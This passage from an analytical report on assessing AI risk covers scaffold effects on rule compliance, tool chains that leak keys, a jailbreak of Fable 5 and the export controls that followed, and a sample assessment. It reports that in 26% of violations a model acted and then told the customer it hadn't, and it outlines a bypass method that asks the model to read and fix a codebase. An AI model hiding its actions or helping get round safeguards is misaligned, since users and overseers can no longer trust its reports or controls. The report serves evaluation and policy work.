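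| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 91.7 | 89.7 | 82.1 | 88.5 | 93.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.6 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 91.7 | 92.3 |

Qwen was the most compliant of the four models when a second copy of the model checked its actions, and the least compliant when it had to search for the rules. Its compliance differed by 11.5 points, or 18 cases, between the two setups. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the scaffold made no detectable difference. The test of whether scaffolds affect some models more than others fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), so the apparent difference between models might be chance. Huyut also cites an earlier study of six models in which the scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in measured safety. An assessor can't assume that a new scaffold will or won't change a model's behaviour.

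The review by a second copy cut rule-breaking from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases without making the system refuse more permitted requests. It didn't improve compliance with the 14-day limit, probably because the second copy also miscounted the days. Huyut concludes that a scaffold can't change whether a model can count days. That is true of these five scaffolds, which all gave the model the same tools, but one with a date calculator might well fix the problem.

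In 26% of the violations, the model took an action and then told the customer it hadn't. Anyone who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it supports measuring propensity from the log of actions rather than from what the model writes about them.

### Harmless tools that leak a key

A system can also do damage that neither its model nor any one of its tools could do alone. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with three tools. The first reads the secret key for an online service and keeps it in memory that all the tools share. The second copies the shared memory to a log file, and the third uploads the log file to an outside debugging service. Once the agent has used all three during ordinary work, it has leaked the key to the debugging service.

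The conditional analysis of capabilities doesn't fit this case, because nothing in the agent aims to leak the key. To assess accident risk, the assessor needs to ask what outcomes the system could cause, whether or not anyone or anything is aiming at them.

Running the agent a few hundred times might never trigger such a leak, so Santra and colleagues instead wrote a program that analyzes the code, tracing which data can reach which tool. The program uses a language model to identify the purpose of parts of the code, but the model can't overrule anything the tracing has established. In 43 real agents, the program found 123 paths through which someone could run their own code or get at credentials. The researchers confirmed by hand that each path exists, and built working exploits for ten of the serious flaws they found. A path in the code isn't always usable in practice, so the 123 paths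 are not all proven vulnerabilities.

An assessor can predict what a system will do by reading its code, much as one can predict that a vase will break by examining the glass. This gives the assessor a second method besides testing behaviour, and one can fail when the other doesn't. However, reading the code only covers what the assessor can see, which excludes remote services and the model's own weights.

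### Whether the risk depends on real reasoning

None of the five steps refers to reasoning. Some people would say that none should, because only a system's effects matter. A bank loses the same money whether the system that attacked it reasoned or matched a pattern from its training data, and the leaked key required no reasoning about keys.

That seems right about harm that has already happened, but risk assessment is mostly about untested cases, where it helps to know how the system gets its results. Imagine two systems that each find flaws in the same 30 of 50 programs. One recognises types of flaw that appear in published lists. The other works out how a user's input travels through a program and where it could do damage. If the banks fix every flaw of the listed types, the first system becomes nearly useless to an attacker, but the second doesn't. The banks couldn't have used the original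 test scores to tell which system they were dealing with.

In Huyut's results, the failures were concentrated in two sets of rules, one with a 14-day limit on withdrawing from a loan and the other with a 13-month limit on claims about unauthorised payments. If the models failed on both because they can't count days reliably, a bank that adds a rule with a 30-day limit can predict failures there too before running any tests.

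Evidence about the process helps predict what a system will do, and researchers can get it by varying the questions and altering the internal steps. Some philosophers hold that real reasoning also requires the system to "take" its premises to support its conclusions. Whether it does so makes no difference to the banks, and an assessor can leave that question open and still have a good idea of what the system will do next.

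### What companies and laws attach the capability to

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had critical capabilities in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that Astra met the threshold for such capabilities. In the first statement, OpenAI acknowledged that failed attempts to show a capability don't prove its absence. The second is a positive claim, so it needs evidence that Astra has the capabilities.

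OpenAI attaches the rating to the model, but the definition also depends on a scaffold, because it covers what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". A conditional claim like this is useful, for example, to a company deciding how carefully to guard the weights, because someone who steals them could run the model in a good scaffold. But unless OpenAI specifies which tools and what access, outsiders can't check the claim or tell whether it applies to the system they use.

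The EU's AI Act treats models and systems separately. According to its preamble, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The Act has rules for high-risk systems, which depend on what the system is for, and other rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for models since August 2026, and can evaluate a model itself or restrict its availability. The main duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028. They include making the system robust against manipulation, but the Act doesn't define "robust" in a measurable way. If a regulator used the AI judge's jailbreak rate to measure robustness, it would count neat refusals as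 breaches.

Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, as published in July 2025, agree to bring out a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, and to test it with scaffolds and tools like those it is expected to be used with. This narrows the gap between the model as tested and the systems that could be built with it, because the developer must take the second of the five steps on behalf of people who will build those systems later.

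California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, which is a public baseline. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute, which is a test of attribution. The law doesn't say how to measure a material contribution. If the model and scaffold interact strongly, removing either one might eliminate nearly all of the harm, in which case both contributed materially. Because of the training threshold, the law also doesn't cover a pipeline built around a tiny model, however many flaws the pipeline finds.

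### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners who do defensive security work. The two were the same model with different safeguards, as were the later 5.1 versions. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the method as essentially asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws.

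On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, sent Anthropic a letter ordering it not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern as those who might cause harm, but Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger.

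The finding was about Fable 5 with a particular kind of prompt and a particular task, but the order covered every foreign national's use of both models for any purpose. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that earlier rules covered model weights, and that the Commerce Department had long advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Controls on weights are aimed at people who might copy the model and build a new scaffold around it, while controls on remote use affect every deployed system that calls the model, including office tools that weren't designed for hacking. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

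The administration and Anthropic disagreed about which capabilities the bypass gave access to. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, unnamed administration officials claimed that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

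If Anthropic's tests are right, the demonstration didn't require any special capability, but the bypass might still have been able to produce something worse. A few easy flaws give only a lower bound on what the method allows, just as a developer's tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. A better test would try the method on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, and the officials were defending a decision they had already made. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that there had been no review across government agencies and that none was required.

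On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a listed group of organisations to use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he referred to "diversion risks", the danger that the model would reach the wrong people. Restoring the version with fewer safeguards first makes sense if the danger depends partly on who uses the model, so that a short list of approved users is itself a strong safeguard.

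Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic says that government testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic mentions no change to the model in its account of the fix, so the deployed system, rather than the model, had become safe enough to release.

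When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the service passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws and produced the same demonstration. On Anthropic's own evidence, then, the new classifier probably did little to keep those findings from an attacker, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stopped them. The classifier would matter more if the technique could also have given an attacker access to a capability that only Fable 5's underlying model has.

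Anthropic and several other companies have since begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It rates a jailbreak by how much capability the user gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily people could discover it. Under the draft, as *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* describes it, a jailbreak scores zero if a public tool does equally well in an equivalent scaffold, within a reasonable time and without extra expert help. That rule prevents the diagonal comparison of two models in different scaffolds. It also includes weaker AI models in the baseline, which California's law doesn't. With a scale like this, the June dispute would have been about a question that a third party could test.

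### Who should assess the scaffold

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* argues that whoever builds the scaffold should have a duty to assess the resulting system. The scaffold builder controls what the system does and is best placed to foresee it. In the planted-flaw experiment, the system found all nine flaws with the pattern search and handmade inputs that people had added, and none without them. The developer of the small model could hardly have tested for that.

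Parts of EU law already follow a similar principle. Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, takes on the provider's duties. The Cyber Resilience Act makes a manufacturer responsible for the security of the whole product, including free software made by others.

But a scaffold builder can easily escape both the rules for models and the rules for systems. Under Commission guidance from July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Writing a scaffold takes no training, so its builder could turn a harmless model into a dangerous system without becoming the model's provider. The rules for systems may not apply either if the builder uses the system internally and never puts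 it on the market.

The proposed duty would fall on people who publish or rely on capability figures, such as evaluators, companies that build products on models, and buyers. The researchers don't expect attackers to comply. They want the figures behind decisions to be accurate, and they leave open who should pay when a scaffold causes harm. The duty may be expensive for small developers, and a builder can't foresee everything a system will do, especially if the underlying model changes. It seems reasonable to ask for a thorough assessment only when the scaffold removes safeguards or adds dangerous tools, such as a code scanner that can also run attacks.

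The researchers want model developers to publish their test results as lower bounds on a model's capabilities, along with the elicitation conditions. They also want developers to test especially thoroughly before releasing a model's weights, because a release can't be undone.

The same argument is also a good reason to restrict models. If a developer can't discover everything others might get a model to do, holding it back is a sensible precaution, and it may be the only one that affects people who ignore duties to assess. Many attackers also don't know how to build a good scaffold, so with only the small model from the planted-flaw experiment, they probably couldn't have triggered any of the flaws.

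*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* replies that policies on AI attacks mainly concern states and organised criminals, who can build scaffolds, and that others can copy a published scaffold. Restrictions also affect defenders. In Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), Danny Jenkins, head of the security company ThreatLocker, argued that the June controls bound only organisations that urgently needed to test their own systems, since powerful models would spread anyway. The National Security Agency was among the users who lost access to Mythos.

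How much it helps to restrict a model depends mostly on how capable the publicly available alternatives are. If attackers can download a model that does nearly as well in the same scaffold, withholding the better one hurts defenders more than attackers. If the best alternative is six months behind, the restriction delays attackers by up to six months, which is useful if defenders still have access to the restricted model and use the time to fix their software.

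### A sample assessment

This invented assessment continues the example of the 50 banking programs. Each line is specific enough that someone else could disprove it if it were wrong.

| Part | Statement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | With safeguards off, this model in this scaffold finds an unpublished flaw in 30 of 50 banking programs, given one attempt of up to 10 hours on each | Repeat the test, then try 50 new programs |
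| Who might cause harm | A criminal group with three skilled programmers and $100,000 | Look for past attacks by smaller or poorer groups |
| Their scaffold | They could build one as good as ours within a month | Give three outside programmers a month and compare the results |
| Public baseline | The best model they can download finds 12 of the 50 in the same scaffold with the same budget, which is 36 percentage points fewer, give or take 18 | Find a public model or tool that does better |
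| Safeguards | Five testers with 200 hours each got usable flaw reports for 2 of the 50 programs through the public service | Pay new testers to try, and have an engineer reproduce each flaw they report |
| Propensity | In 300 ordinary repair tasks with a forbidden server within reach, the system never tried to enter it, so the rate on tasks like these is probably below 1% | Read the action logs, then change the tasks and the scaffold |
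| Conclusion | The group would gain a great deal from stolen weights, but less from the public service than from the model it can already download | Repeat the assessment if anyone changes the model, scaffold or safeguards, or if a public model finds 24 of the 50 |
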